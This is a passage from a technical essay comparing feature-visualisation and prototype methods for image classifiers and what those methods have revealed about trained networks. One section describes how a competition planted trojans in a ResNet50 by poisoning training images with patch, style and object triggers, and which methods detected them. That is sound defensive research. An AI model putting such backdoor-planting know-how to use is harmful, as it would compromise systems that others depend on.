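The stored values are also computed over all classes together. Suppose a channel for orange scales has an average activation of 5 in photographs of goldfish and 0 in photographs of 999 other, equally common classes. Its stored mean is 0.005, so a single convincing goldfish is far from the target and the penalty discourages the scales. A batch with one image of every class avoids this conflict because its mean is also 0.005.

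Batch size matters a great deal in practice. Görgün and colleagues ran DeepInversion on a ResNet50 and tested the images with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. CLIP recognised the intended class in 29.9% of images made in batches of 64, but in only 4.7% of images made one at a time.

### Sort-matching in VITAL

Different sets of activations can have the same mean and variance. For example, activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 at four positions in a channel have a mean of 2 and a variance of 12. So do two activations of about 5.5 and two of about −1.5, which represent a quite different picture. Görgün and colleagues observed that real activations often don't follow a Gaussian distribution, which a mean and variance would fully specify. Their method, VITAL, therefore matches all the activation values.

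For a class, VITAL takes 50 random training photographs as reference images. It sorts each photograph's activations in a channel from largest to smallest, regardless of position, and averages the sorted lists. The generated image's largest activation then gets the first value in the averaged list as its target, the second largest gets the second value, and so on. For one channel with $n$ positions, the loss is

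$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a_i - t_{r(i)}\big)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the generated image's activation at position $i$, $r(i)$ is that activation's rank, and $t_k$ is the $k$-th value in the averaged list. A very small change to the image usually leaves the ranks unchanged, so the program can treat the targets as fixed and compute a gradient through $a_i$.

Sorting also removes the class mean's bias towards scattered fragments. If a goldfish produces an activation of 8 in one of four positions and 0 in the others, every sorted list is (8, 0, 0, 0), and so is their average. One goldfish in any position now has a loss of 0. Scattered fragments that produce (3, 2, 2, 1) have a loss of 8.5, and the next optimisation step strengthens the first fragment and fades the others.

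The averaged list can still mix different kinds of photograph. If half the references show one goldfish and half show four, the average is (8, 4, 4, 4), which matches neither group. Clustering the photographs before averaging reduces this problem. Görgün and colleagues did this for three classes, with ten clusters per class and 50 references per cluster, and the resulting images covered different parts of the class.

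VITAL also matches each channel separately, so a channel for ears and a channel for eyes can both have natural distributions in a picture where the ears are below the eyes. Matching deeper layers limits such errors, because their units respond to larger areas, but doesn't prevent them. Görgün and colleagues attribute lost local detail and unrealistic structure to the matching, most visibly in an image of a Persian cat.

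### A typical logit instead of a maximal one

Apart from small penalties on pixel values and roughness, this matching is VITAL's whole loss. It has no term that raises the logit. The logit comes out right anyway, because of the way a ResNet50 ends. The network averages each channel of its last block over all positions, giving $\bar{a}_k$ for channel $k$, and computes

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, \bar{a}_k$$

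If the generated image matches the averaged lists perfectly, each $\bar{a}_k$ equals its average over the reference images, so every logit, including those of the wrong classes, also equals its average over those images.

The published scores fit this derivation well. ResNet50 gives photographs of tigers a probability of about 0.86 for "tiger" and 0.14 for "tiger cat", and it gives VITAL's tiger image the same probabilities. It gives DeepInversion's image 0.998 for "tiger". Tagade and Rumbelow's definition requires both natural activations and a maximal logit, but VITAL optimises only for natural activations.

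For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target unit before sorting. Photographs that activate a detector for birds' beaks, for example, often contain grass, and matching all the activations would reproduce the grass. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target's activation backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed.

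Class images are normally generated without this weighting. When Görgün and colleagues tried it on "agaric", a class of mushrooms, the picture kept the cap and its colouring but lost the stem. They describe a trade-off between showing the whole mushroom, which people want to see, and showing only the part the classifier seems to rely on. An ordinary VITAL image may therefore show parts of the object that hardly affect the class score.

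### Scores on ResNet50

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with DeepInversion and with two methods that optimise the waves making up an image. One, labelled "Fourier", uses the coordinates introduced by Olah and colleagues. The other, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave and comes from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023). Each method produced three images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

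| | Classified correctly by ResNet50 | FID (lower is better) | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

The near-perfect accuracy of the first two methods is unsurprising, since DeepInversion optimises the class probability directly and VITAL matches the activations from which ResNet50 computes it. The poor accuracy of MACO and the Fourier method is more surprising, because both maximise the class logit. They probably do badly because they optimise small random crops enlarged to the full input size, so the classifier doesn't process the whole picture until the test. The comparison ran the Fourier method with MACO's crops instead of Olah's original transformations, so its 21.3% accuracy may understate how well the original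 method works.

FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images by their features in a late layer of some network. It fits a Gaussian to each set, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, and computes

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single feature, this distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If photographs have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The second term penalises a set of images that vary too little, even if each one is good.

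For the CLIP test, Görgün and colleagues turned each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and averaged CLIP's encodings of them. CLIP recognises an image if its encoding of the image is closest to the average for the right class.

### Why the better FID goes with worse recognition

DeepInversion has a clearly better FID than VITAL, yet CLIP recognises its images less than half as often as VITAL's. This is largely because FID used the features of ResNet50, the same network the methods had optimised the images for. DeepInversion pushes the means and variances of ResNet50's channels towards natural values, and FID then compares means and covariances in ResNet50, so a low score is partly a sign that the optimisation worked.

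DenseNet121, another of the tested networks, provides a check on this because Görgün and colleagues computed FID, where lower is better, for its images in two ways. In DenseNet121's own features, DeepInversion scores slightly better than VITAL (0.20 against 0.27). In ResNet50's features, which neither method had optimised, VITAL scores better (79.4 against 93.3). The two scales are not comparable because the networks' features differ in size. CLIP recognises 58.7% of VITAL's DenseNet121 images and 10.0% of DeepInversion's.

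VITAL probably also scores worse because its images lack variety. It optimises each image towards an average over 50 photographs, so the images differ from each other less than photographs do. An average over only five photographs keeps more of what is peculiar to each one. With five references, FID improved from 58.8 to 40.3, but recognition by CLIP fell from 66.6% to 57.6%.

CLIP is the fairer test here because no method optimised for it, but a high recognition rate doesn't mean that an image is natural. For the vision transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's images and only 64.8% of real photographs. A high rate also doesn't mean that an image shows what the classifier has learned. A method that returned a training photograph would score about as well as real photographs do, but would reveal nothing about the classifier.

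### Changing the layers and the references

In a test in the VITAL appendix, Görgün and colleagues matched the activations of one block of ResNet50 at a time. Judged by eye, the earliest block supplied colours and textures, while deeper blocks supplied shape and structure, along with more fine noise. They write in the main text that matching the first and last blocks is enough for high-quality images, but in the appendix they judge, again by eye, that matching all five gives more realistic ones. Their experiments used all five.

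In the second test, they corrupted the references by adding photographs from outside the class:

| Photographs added from outside the class | Classified correctly by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.93% | 47.3% |

According to the VITAL paper, even the corrupted images are much better than those of earlier methods. ResNet50's accuracy doesn't change at all, and the logit formula suggests why. When 20 photographs from other classes are added to 50 of goldfish, the goldfish still contribute five sevenths of every average. If the added photographs all come from different classes, each of those classes contributes only one seventieth, so "goldfish" easily keeps the highest logit. The picture still becomes harder to recognise, because it now contains material from the wrong photographs. The classifier's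 prediction is therefore a poor check on whether the content of a VITAL image belongs to the class.

### Two studies with people

Fifty-eight volunteers judged images from VITAL and its competitors in three tasks. They rated how well an image matched a given class name, then how well an image generated for an inner unit matched the photograph crops that activate that unit most. Finally, they described class images in their own words, and a sentence encoder compared the descriptions with the hidden class names.

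VITAL did best in all three tasks. In the first two, it received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as the other methods. In the third, the median similarity between description and class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. The fifth percentile was close to 0.5 for VITAL, compared with 0.25 for the others.

The third task is the most convincing because the participants had no hint about the answer. The second task's design favours VITAL, which builds its images of inner units by matching the same kind of crops that the participants saw. None of the three tasks measures whether people understood the network better.

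A second study, with 42 people, came closer to testing that. It used an earlier protocol to measure whether visualisations help people predict how a change to a photograph, such as covering part of it, affects a unit's activation. For class units, people answered correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. For inner units, the figures were 95.2% for VITAL, 88.9% for MACO and 87.3% for Fourier.

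The study covered only four classes and nine inner units, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the gaps are far smaller than in the ratings or in CLIP's results. People could make good predictions from MACO's images even though CLIP recognises few of them, so an image can evidently show what a unit responds to even when it is hard to recognise.

### Priors on the image

Methods that restrict the image itself need some model of what natural images look like, known as a prior. In the objective that Montavon and colleagues describe for finding the most likely input for a class, the prior is the second term:

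$$\max_x \; \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The two terms have very different ranges. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, going from chance to certainty raises $\log p(c \mid x)$ from about −6.9 to 0. The other term, $\log p(x)$, is the log of a density over 150,528 pixel values, and a little noise can change it by thousands. Once the classifier is confident, almost all remaining differences in score between candidate images come from $p(x)$. The optimiser can therefore still produce noise if the prior is vague, while a detailed prior fills in everything that the classifier left open.

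Even a method with no explicit prior has a hidden one, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Maximising a score $s(x)$ minus a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ gives the same image as finding the peak of a distribution proportional to

$$e^{s(x)} \, e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The second factor acts as the prior. For the squared-norm penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013, this prior is a Gaussian in which every pixel varies independently around the average image. Images drawn from that Gaussian look like static, which is why the penalty did little to prevent it.

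MACO replaces the penalty with a strict rule. Fel and colleagues noticed that Olah's method, applied to a vision transformer, put far more energy into fine detail than photographs contain. It had not done so with older networks such as VGG. A wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Experiments on human vision had found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

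$$\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ S_c\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big]$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, and $\tau$ is a random crop with a little added noise. The rule halves the number of values to optimise and leaves no penalty weight to tune. It also fixes the image's total contrast, because the sum of the squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes. Erhan and colleagues kept the contrast fixed in 2009 by rescaling the image after every step.

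Natural magnitudes rule out little besides an excess of fine grain. Combined with random phases, they produce something like a picture of clouds. They can also force unwanted detail into a picture. A photograph of a goldfish in clear water is mostly smooth, but a MACO image always contains the average amount of detail. Fel and colleagues reduce the visual clutter with a transparency map, which fades the areas where the gradients, averaged over the whole run, were weak.

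They excluded methods with learned priors from their benchmark, arguing that such methods inevitably get a lower FID by forcing images to look natural. A similar objection applies to comparing MACO with VITAL, because MACO uses the same magnitudes for every class, while VITAL starts from 50 photographs of the class it is supposed to depict.

### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Zhou and colleagues ask for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to the natural images $p$ while reaching a chosen average score $m$:

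$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[s(x)] \ge m$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over samples from $q$, and it measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. The constraint is "soft" because only the average has to reach $m$, so individual images may fall short. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

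with a larger $\beta$ for a more demanding $m$.

Suppose there are only three natural images, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and scores of 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become about 67%, 18% and 15%. With $\beta = 3$, they become about 1%, 2% and 97%. So with a small $\beta$ we can see how the score shifts probability among ordinary images, while a large $\beta$ puts nearly all of it on the highest-scoring ones.

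If $s(x)$ is $\log p(c \mid x)$ and $\beta$ is 1, the solution is the distribution $p(x \mid c)$, and Montavon's objective is maximised at the peak of this distribution. Sampling from the distribution has an advantage over finding its peak, because in a space with many dimensions the peak can be as untypical as the exact class mean.

Zhou and colleagues draw samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step. Their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image at every step, computes the score's gradient through that estimate and moves the image in the direction that raises the score. The resulting samples only approximate the ideal distribution, because exact guidance would require a correction for each noise level, and nobody can compute that correction directly.

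EnergyDPS was tested on features from a middle layer of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and not on class logits. The features were found by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On 100 random features, with activations kept at similar levels, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO.

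Four people and two AI models also rated how clearly the images in sets of four shared a concept, without knowing which method had made them. Every rater scored EnergyDPS higher than MACO, but on a scale from 1 to 4 the gap was 0.13 for one person and 2.55 for another. The main text gives average human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO, while the individual scores in the appendix average 2.88 and 2.02.

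One of their examples shows why a single extreme image can mislead. For a feature related to tennis, samples with moderate activations showed green courts and painted lines, often with no ball. As the activation rose, the ball became prominent and the surroundings mattered less, so maximising the activation would have shown only the ball.

There is still a trade-off between naturalness and activation. For another feature, raising the mean activation from about 6 to 16 more than doubled the samples' distance from unguided ones. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a natural-image prior can hide evidence that the model relies on but that doesn't look natural.

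### Pictures from a text-to-image generator

ProDG, by Borycki and colleagues, uses a much stronger prior, the generator FLUX. Its loss rewards purity and variety, and penalises text encodings that move far from the class name they started from. Removing that penalty made the pictures less consistent in meaning.

ProDG's pictures are varied and look realistic. In a user study, participants saw two explanations of an ImageNet photograph, one starting from the class names that activated the classifier's channels most and one from random class names. They picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that use real image patches.

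The test doesn't show how much the optimisation contributed. FLUX can already draw a tortoise from the word "tortoise", and matching that drawing to a photograph of a tortoise requires no knowledge of the classifier's channels. A better control would use the same class names without adjusting their encodings. Any improvement over that control would come from the classifier's gradients.

Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator limits what the method can find. If a concept is entirely foreign to FLUX, the optimisation may fail to produce a valid picture, and specialised fields would need their own generators. Someone with confidential medical scans would then have to find a generator trained on similar scans, so the method would still depend on medical data.

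### How much of the picture comes from the model

The methods differ most in the outside material that they add:

| Method | What the optimisation raises | Source of naturalness | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | Class probability | Activation means and variances over all classes | A network with batch normalisation |
| VITAL | Nothing directly | Activation distributions of the reference images | About 50 photographs per class |
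| MACO | A logit or a unit's activation | Average wave magnitudes of natural images | One set of magnitudes for all classes |
| EnergyDPS | A feature's activation | A diffusion model | A generator trained on suitable images |
| ProDG | A channel's purity | FLUX | A text-to-image generator and class names |

A classifier might recognise goldfish only by their colour, yet still have channels for fins and eyes because it uses them to recognise other fish. Maximising the goldfish logit alone would produce patches of orange, perhaps with some noise. VITAL would produce a whole fish, because its loss weights the fin and colour channels equally, regardless of their weights in the logit. The image would accurately show which features the network detects in photographs of goldfish, but it would wrongly suggest that the classification depends on all of them.

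An activation loss can only transfer what the matched layers encode. The first block of a network preserves much of the input, including colours and textures that later layers may ignore, so matching that block makes the picture more attractive but less dependent on what the network does later.

EnergyDPS, applied to the same goldfish logit, should produce natural images with a lot of orange, such as fish, fruit or perhaps a sunset. A single sample could be as misleading as VITAL's fish. A large set would be more informative because the orange would be the only thing all the samples shared. This works only if the generator can vary the rest of the image, and a diffusion model trained on photographs of aquariums would put a fish in every sample.

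The most direct way to find out what the outside material contributes is to change it while keeping the model fixed. VITAL did this by corrupting its references, which changed the pictures but not ResNet50's prediction. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, and the quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that an explanation always depends on the chosen prior.

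In a stricter version of the test, they kept one feature's activation between about 16 and 18 and added a second objective that rewarded similarity to a description of a great white shark. The content of the images changed substantially as they strengthened that objective. The same activation is therefore compatible with very different images, and something other than the feature determines which one a viewer sees.

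The opposite test keeps the photographs the same and changes the network. Görgün and colleagues applied VITAL to five networks, and CLIP recognised 56% to 68% of each network's images. But all five had learned the same classes from ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate what the networks learned from what the photographs supplied. Running VITAL on an untrained ResNet50 with the same 50 photographs of goldfish would separate them. Any goldfish that appeared could not come from training, so only what a trained network added to it would be evidence of what that network had learned.

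## What prototypes have been used to find in models

Predicting a network's behaviour from a picture is one way to test whether the picture reflects what the network has learned. If a detail comes from leftover noise or from outside photographs, predictions based on it will usually fail. Tagade and Rumbelow made two predictions from prototypes of ResNet-18 and tested them on new photographs. In 2024, they entered their method in a competition to find planted faults, where the organisers knew the right answers.

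### From a picture to a hypothesis

The procedure starts with looking for something in the prototype that the class name doesn't imply, such as a hand holding the fish in a goldfish prototype. The next step is to form a prediction from it, for example that the classifier recognises goldfish more often when there is a hand in the picture. To test this, one compares the classifier's accuracy on photographs with and without hands that are otherwise as similar as possible. Comparing the prototypes of two related classes can also suggest which feature would make the classifier assign a photograph to one class instead of the other.

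Researchers can form the hypothesis without a test set, but they need new photographs to test it. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, and very few may show the combination in question. With a hypothesis, researchers know which photographs to collect.

### The academic gown

ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face. Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would recognise gowns more accurately on lighter-skinned than on darker-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet and tried to keep image quality, setting and size similar. The network's accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned wearers and 60% for darker-skinned wearers. The average probabilities it gave to "academic gown" were 0.62 and 0.54 respectively.

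The difference is in the predicted direction, but the sets are small. The standard test for two proportions divides the difference by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.725 - 0.60}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.6625 \times 0.3375 / 50}} \approx 1.3$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, $\bar p$ is their average and $n$ is the number of photographs in each set. A result usually counts as significant if $z$ is above 1.96. If the network were equally accurate for both groups, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no bias and severe bias. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12.5 points would require about 220 photographs in each set.

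The reported numbers are also inconsistent. With 50 photographs, 36 correct answers give 72% and 37 give 74%, so 72.5% is impossible. With 40 photographs, both 72.5% (29 correct) and 60% (24 correct) are possible. If each set had 40 photographs, $z$ would fall to about 1.2.

Even a significant gap could have causes other than skin colour, because photographs of different people also differ in lighting, gown colour and how much of the frame the gown fills. Editing the skin colour in each photograph and running the network on both versions would remove these differences. An even easier check would be to darken the face in the prototype and see how far the gown logit falls.

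Tagade and Rumbelow looked through ImageNet's training photographs and reported that lighter-skinned people are over-represented. This makes the bias more plausible, but someone who knew about the imbalance could have predicted it without a prototype.

### Mortarboards and faces

The second prediction came from comparing the prototypes for "mortarboard", the flat square cap that graduates wear, and "academic gown". The face was much weaker in the mortarboard prototype, so Tagade and Rumbelow expected ResNet-18 to mistake mortarboards for academic gowns when a face was also visible. They made sure that none of the test photographs with faces contained a gown.

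| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "mortarboard" | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

This gap is larger, but its significance depends on the size of the sets, which the paper doesn't give. With 50 photographs in each, $z$ would be about 2.8, well above the threshold. But 92.3% could be just 12 out of 13 photographs, and 70.5% needs at least 44. With sets of those sizes, $z$ would be only about 1.6.

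The probabilities are better evidence than the accuracies. When a face is present, the average probability ResNet-18 gives to "academic gown" rises by 0.20. Half of this comes from "mortarboard" and half from the other 998 classes, whose combined probability falls from 0.18 to 0.08. The shift is therefore specific to the class that the prototypes pointed to. If faces simply made the photographs harder to classify, the other classes should have gained probability.

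The face itself may not be responsible. A photograph with a face usually shows shoulders too, and a dark jacket can look like a gown. The cap is also likely to be smaller in the frame than in a photograph of a mortarboard alone. Covering the face while leaving the clothes visible would help separate these explanations.

Detectors often rely on things that usually appear with an object. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) measured how well a detector can do with little else. The study trained simple linear detectors on a ResNet50's activations for 148 kinds of object, such as horses. It then trained a second detector for each object, whose positive examples were all photographs that didn't contain the object but that the first detector had mistaken for it. These second detectors averaged 74% accuracy at recognising the real objects, compared with 81% for the first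 ones and 50% for guessing. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show which features a detector uses, but an unexpected face in a prototype can help to identify them.

Two cases are too few to show how often prototypes lead to correct hypotheses. Tagade and Rumbelow don't say how many prototypes they inspected before choosing these, or whether other predictions failed. In a stronger study, researchers would write down one prediction for each of, say, 50 randomly chosen classes before running any tests, then report how many were correct. They should also ask a second group of people to make predictions from training photographs alone.

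### A test with known answers

Casper and colleagues' 2024 competition avoids the problem of selected cases, because they had planted the faults themselves. It used a ResNet50 from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, which had learned 12 publicly known trojans and four secret ones. To plant them, the team altered a small share of ImageNet's training images and trained the network on the altered collection for two more epochs (passes through the data). This lowered its accuracy on clean photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

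The 12 known trojans were of three types. The success rate is the share of validation images with the trigger for which the trojan worked:

| Type | How the trigger appears | Example | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in another texture | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
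| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on images of one class. A green star, for example, made the model classify wallets as orangutans but was supposed to have no effect on images of other classes. Casper's team picked the target classes at random, so nobody could guess a trigger from the meaning of the class name.

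In the first challenge, each entry supplied ten images or captions for each known trojan. One hundred people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best of the nine methods tested earlier, people had chosen correctly 49% of the time. An entry by Yun and colleagues set a new record. Casper and colleagues chart the human scores for Prototype Generation, Tagade and Rumbelow's entry, but give no average for it in the text. They say that no featured entry was better than another in every respect.

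The second challenge was to name the triggers of the four secret trojans, which were all natural features. The guesses were open-ended:

| Trigger and false answer | Success rate | Prototype Generation | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 | FEUD | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon, "lawn mower" | 24.2% | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Carrot, "drum" | 32.2% | Carrot | Carrot | Carrot | *Basket* | *Barrel* |
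| Chair, "coho salmon" | 17.6% | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | *White dog* |
| Potted plant, "punching bag" | 40.0% | *Christmas tree* | Potted plant | Flowerpot | Potted plant | *Boxing gloves* |

The wrong guesses are in italics. TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 got all four right, Prototype Generation and FEUD three, and SNAFUE one.

Three correct answers out of four are very unlikely to be luck when the answer could be any object. Even the miss was close, since a Christmas tree is a green plant that often stands in a pot. This is the best evidence so far that people can use the method to learn something new about a network. But there were only four cases, and the rules allowed guesses "by any means necessary", so the results also reflect how resourceful each team was. The guessers also knew their own method well, which makes this an easier test of the pictures than the one with 100 outside readers.

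The competition entry used the 2024 variant, which has a cosine objective and a diversity term. Nobody seems to have compared this variant's activations with those that photographs produce, so the competition doesn't test whether natural activations help.

### Why ordinary features hide the triggers

In the competition report by Casper and colleagues, Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that the strong natural features of a class still tended to crowd out the trigger under the new objective. The way the trojans were made helps explain this. For each natural-feature trojan, about 1 in 1,500 training images received the false label, or roughly 850 photographs across ImageNet. The target class also had about 1,300 correctly labelled photographs, which the network had already learned from in its original training. A spoon therefore raises the network's score for "lawn mower", but less than a lawn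 mower does.

Gradient ascent can leave out strong evidence for a class if other evidence is slightly stronger. Suppose a picture has room for ten features, and each wheel adds 3 to the "lawn mower" logit and each spoon adds 2. Ten wheels give a logit of 30, while nine wheels and a spoon give 29, so the picture with the highest logit contains no spoon.

The two entries that identified all four triggers both discounted the target class's ordinary features. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, converts words into directions in the classifier's activation space and measures how strongly a class's logit responds to each direction. It then ranks the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, trains an image generator to make patches that cause the false answer. It penalises patches that resemble the target class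 and compares the trojaned network with a clean one. FEUD, which found three triggers, also steers its first estimate of the trigger away from the target class's features.

A similar comparison would be easy to add to prototypes. Instead of maximising one network's logit, the optimiser could maximise the difference between the suspect network's logit and a clean network's:

$$S_c^{\text{suspect}}(x) - S_c^{\text{clean}}(x)$$

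In the example above, a wheel adds 3 to both logits, so it doesn't affect the difference, while a spoon adds 2 to the difference and would dominate the picture. This comparison requires a clean network with the same classes, which is easy to find for ImageNet but may not exist for a company's private model. The picture could also show harmless differences between the two networks.

Requiring activations close to the class mean would hide rare features even more. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 in the half of the class's photographs that show wheels, and another has an activation of 10 in the 1% that show spoons. Both are 0 otherwise. Their means are 5 and 0.1, and their variances are 25 and 0.99. In the Gaussian model used earlier to combine a logit with a penalty for distance from the mean, the optimum for a unit that varies independently of the others is

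$$a_k^* = \mu_k + \frac{w_k \sigma_k^2}{\lambda}$$

With equal weights of 1 and $\lambda = 5$, the wheel unit rises from 5 to 10, its full strength. The spoon unit rises from 0.1 to about 0.3, which would be practically invisible. For the spoon to appear at full strength, its weight in the logit would have to be 50. The same calculation applies to rare features that aren't faults, such as white scales on a goldfish.

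An image with an obvious spoon is useful to someone looking for the trojan, but it is a poor prototype of "lawn mower" by the 2023 definition. Casper and colleagues suggest that Prototype Generation may be particularly suitable for uncommon features because it makes so few assumptions about what an image should look like. That may be true of the optimisation, which doesn't use the class mean. But users would lose this advantage if they then discarded every image whose activations were far from the class mean.

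### Pathologists reading generated tissue

Medical images are a harder test because the differences between classes are subtle and most people can't judge the results. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers built on UNI, a vision transformer trained on pathology slides. They kept UNI's weights fixed and trained a final layer for each task. One classifier distinguished nine kinds of tissue in colorectal slides, and another distinguished 11 types of cancer.

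For each class in these two tasks, they generated images by maximising the class's logit in Fourier coordinates for 8,192 steps. This objective does not keep the activations natural, so the images are ordinary class visualisations, not prototypes in Tagade and Rumbelow's sense. Four pathologists then assigned real and generated images to classes without discussing the answers together.

The main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $P_o$ for the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce:

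$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the nine tissues, it was 0.75 for real images and 0.31 for generated ones. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, two of them agreed on about 78% of the real images and 39% of the generated ones.

Some tissues remained recognisable. The image for fat contained large empty bubbles, the one for lymphocytes was full of small dark nuclei, and the one for tumour had crowded, irregular glands. The pathologists more often confused connective tissue around a tumour with smooth muscle, which has similar colours and elongated cells. They did much worse on the 11 cancers. Cancers that form glands looked alike whether they came from the colon, the lung or the prostate, and the pathologists sometimes mistook melanoma for lymphoma or breast cancer for kidney cancer.

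Gustav and colleagues also made activation atlases, which are maps of generated images. They recorded the activations of the training images at layer 14 of 24, arranged them on a plane so that similar ones were close together, and divided the plane into a grid. They averaged the activations in each cell and optimised an image to reproduce that average. An atlas image is therefore close to an average of natural activations, like a prototype and unlike a class visualisation, but it lacks a prototype's high logit.

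Agreement on the tissue atlas was 0.58, compared with 0.31 for class visualisations. This suggests that matching natural activations makes images easier to recognise, but the comparison was not controlled. Atlas cells average small groups of similar images instead of whole classes, and the two sets contain different mixtures of tissue. Fine distinctions also remained difficult with matched averages, as agreement on the atlas for the 11 cancers was only 0.11.

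The study gives a more direct reason to be wary of judging an image by its distance from a class mean. Using the final features of three pathology networks, Gustav and colleagues assigned each atlas image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, the square root of the Gaussian penalty $(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$. The resulting labels agreed with the pathologists' hardly better than chance, and most images ended up in a few classes. Gustav and colleagues think this is because real features vary too much within a class to fit a Gaussian.

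Another possible cause is that they optimised the atlas images to match layer 14, which may have made the images' final features unnatural. A different score did much better. It multiplied each of a cell's original activations by the gradient of the class logit, which measures how much that activation matters to the class. On the nine tissues, labels from this score agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other.

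Gustav and colleagues found that the atlases overlapped most for classes on which the pathologists also disagreed in real images. They conclude that the ambiguity comes from the tissue and not from the visualisation. I would not extend this conclusion to the class visualisations, where agreement fell sharply even on tissues the pathologists could tell apart in real images.

The classifiers performed well on all the datasets, so they must have used differences that the pathologists couldn't see in the generated images. Gustav and colleagues did not test whether the images could predict a classifier's mistakes. They describe the images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations.

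### Generated examples in place of test data

*Novel Deep Neural Network Classifier Characterization Metrics with Applications to Dataless Evaluation* (2024) proposes using prototypes to estimate a trained classifier's accuracy when no test data are available, without anyone having to look at the prototypes. The method generates one prototype per class from the network itself, then uses these as seeds to generate $k-1$ more for each class. It uses the resulting $k$ examples per class as a dataset to compute measures of the feature extractor, the part of the network before the final classification, and to derive bounds on test accuracy.

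Generated examples plausibly contain some of this information. If the prototypes for "tiger" and "tiger cat" produce almost the same features, a small variation in a photograph could change the classifier's answer. The classifier can tolerate more variation when the features are far apart.

However, accuracy also depends on the test photographs. ImageNet models, for example, are less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet test set. An estimate computed from the network alone can't match both results, so using it means assuming that the test data resemble the training data.

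The method also relies on generated examples having features like those of real ones. Two prototypes could be far apart in a region of feature space that contains no photographs, even though photographs of the two classes overlap. A condition like Tagade and Rumbelow's may therefore matter more here than when people inspect the pictures, because nobody would notice if a prototype looked wrong.

### Photographs as the baseline

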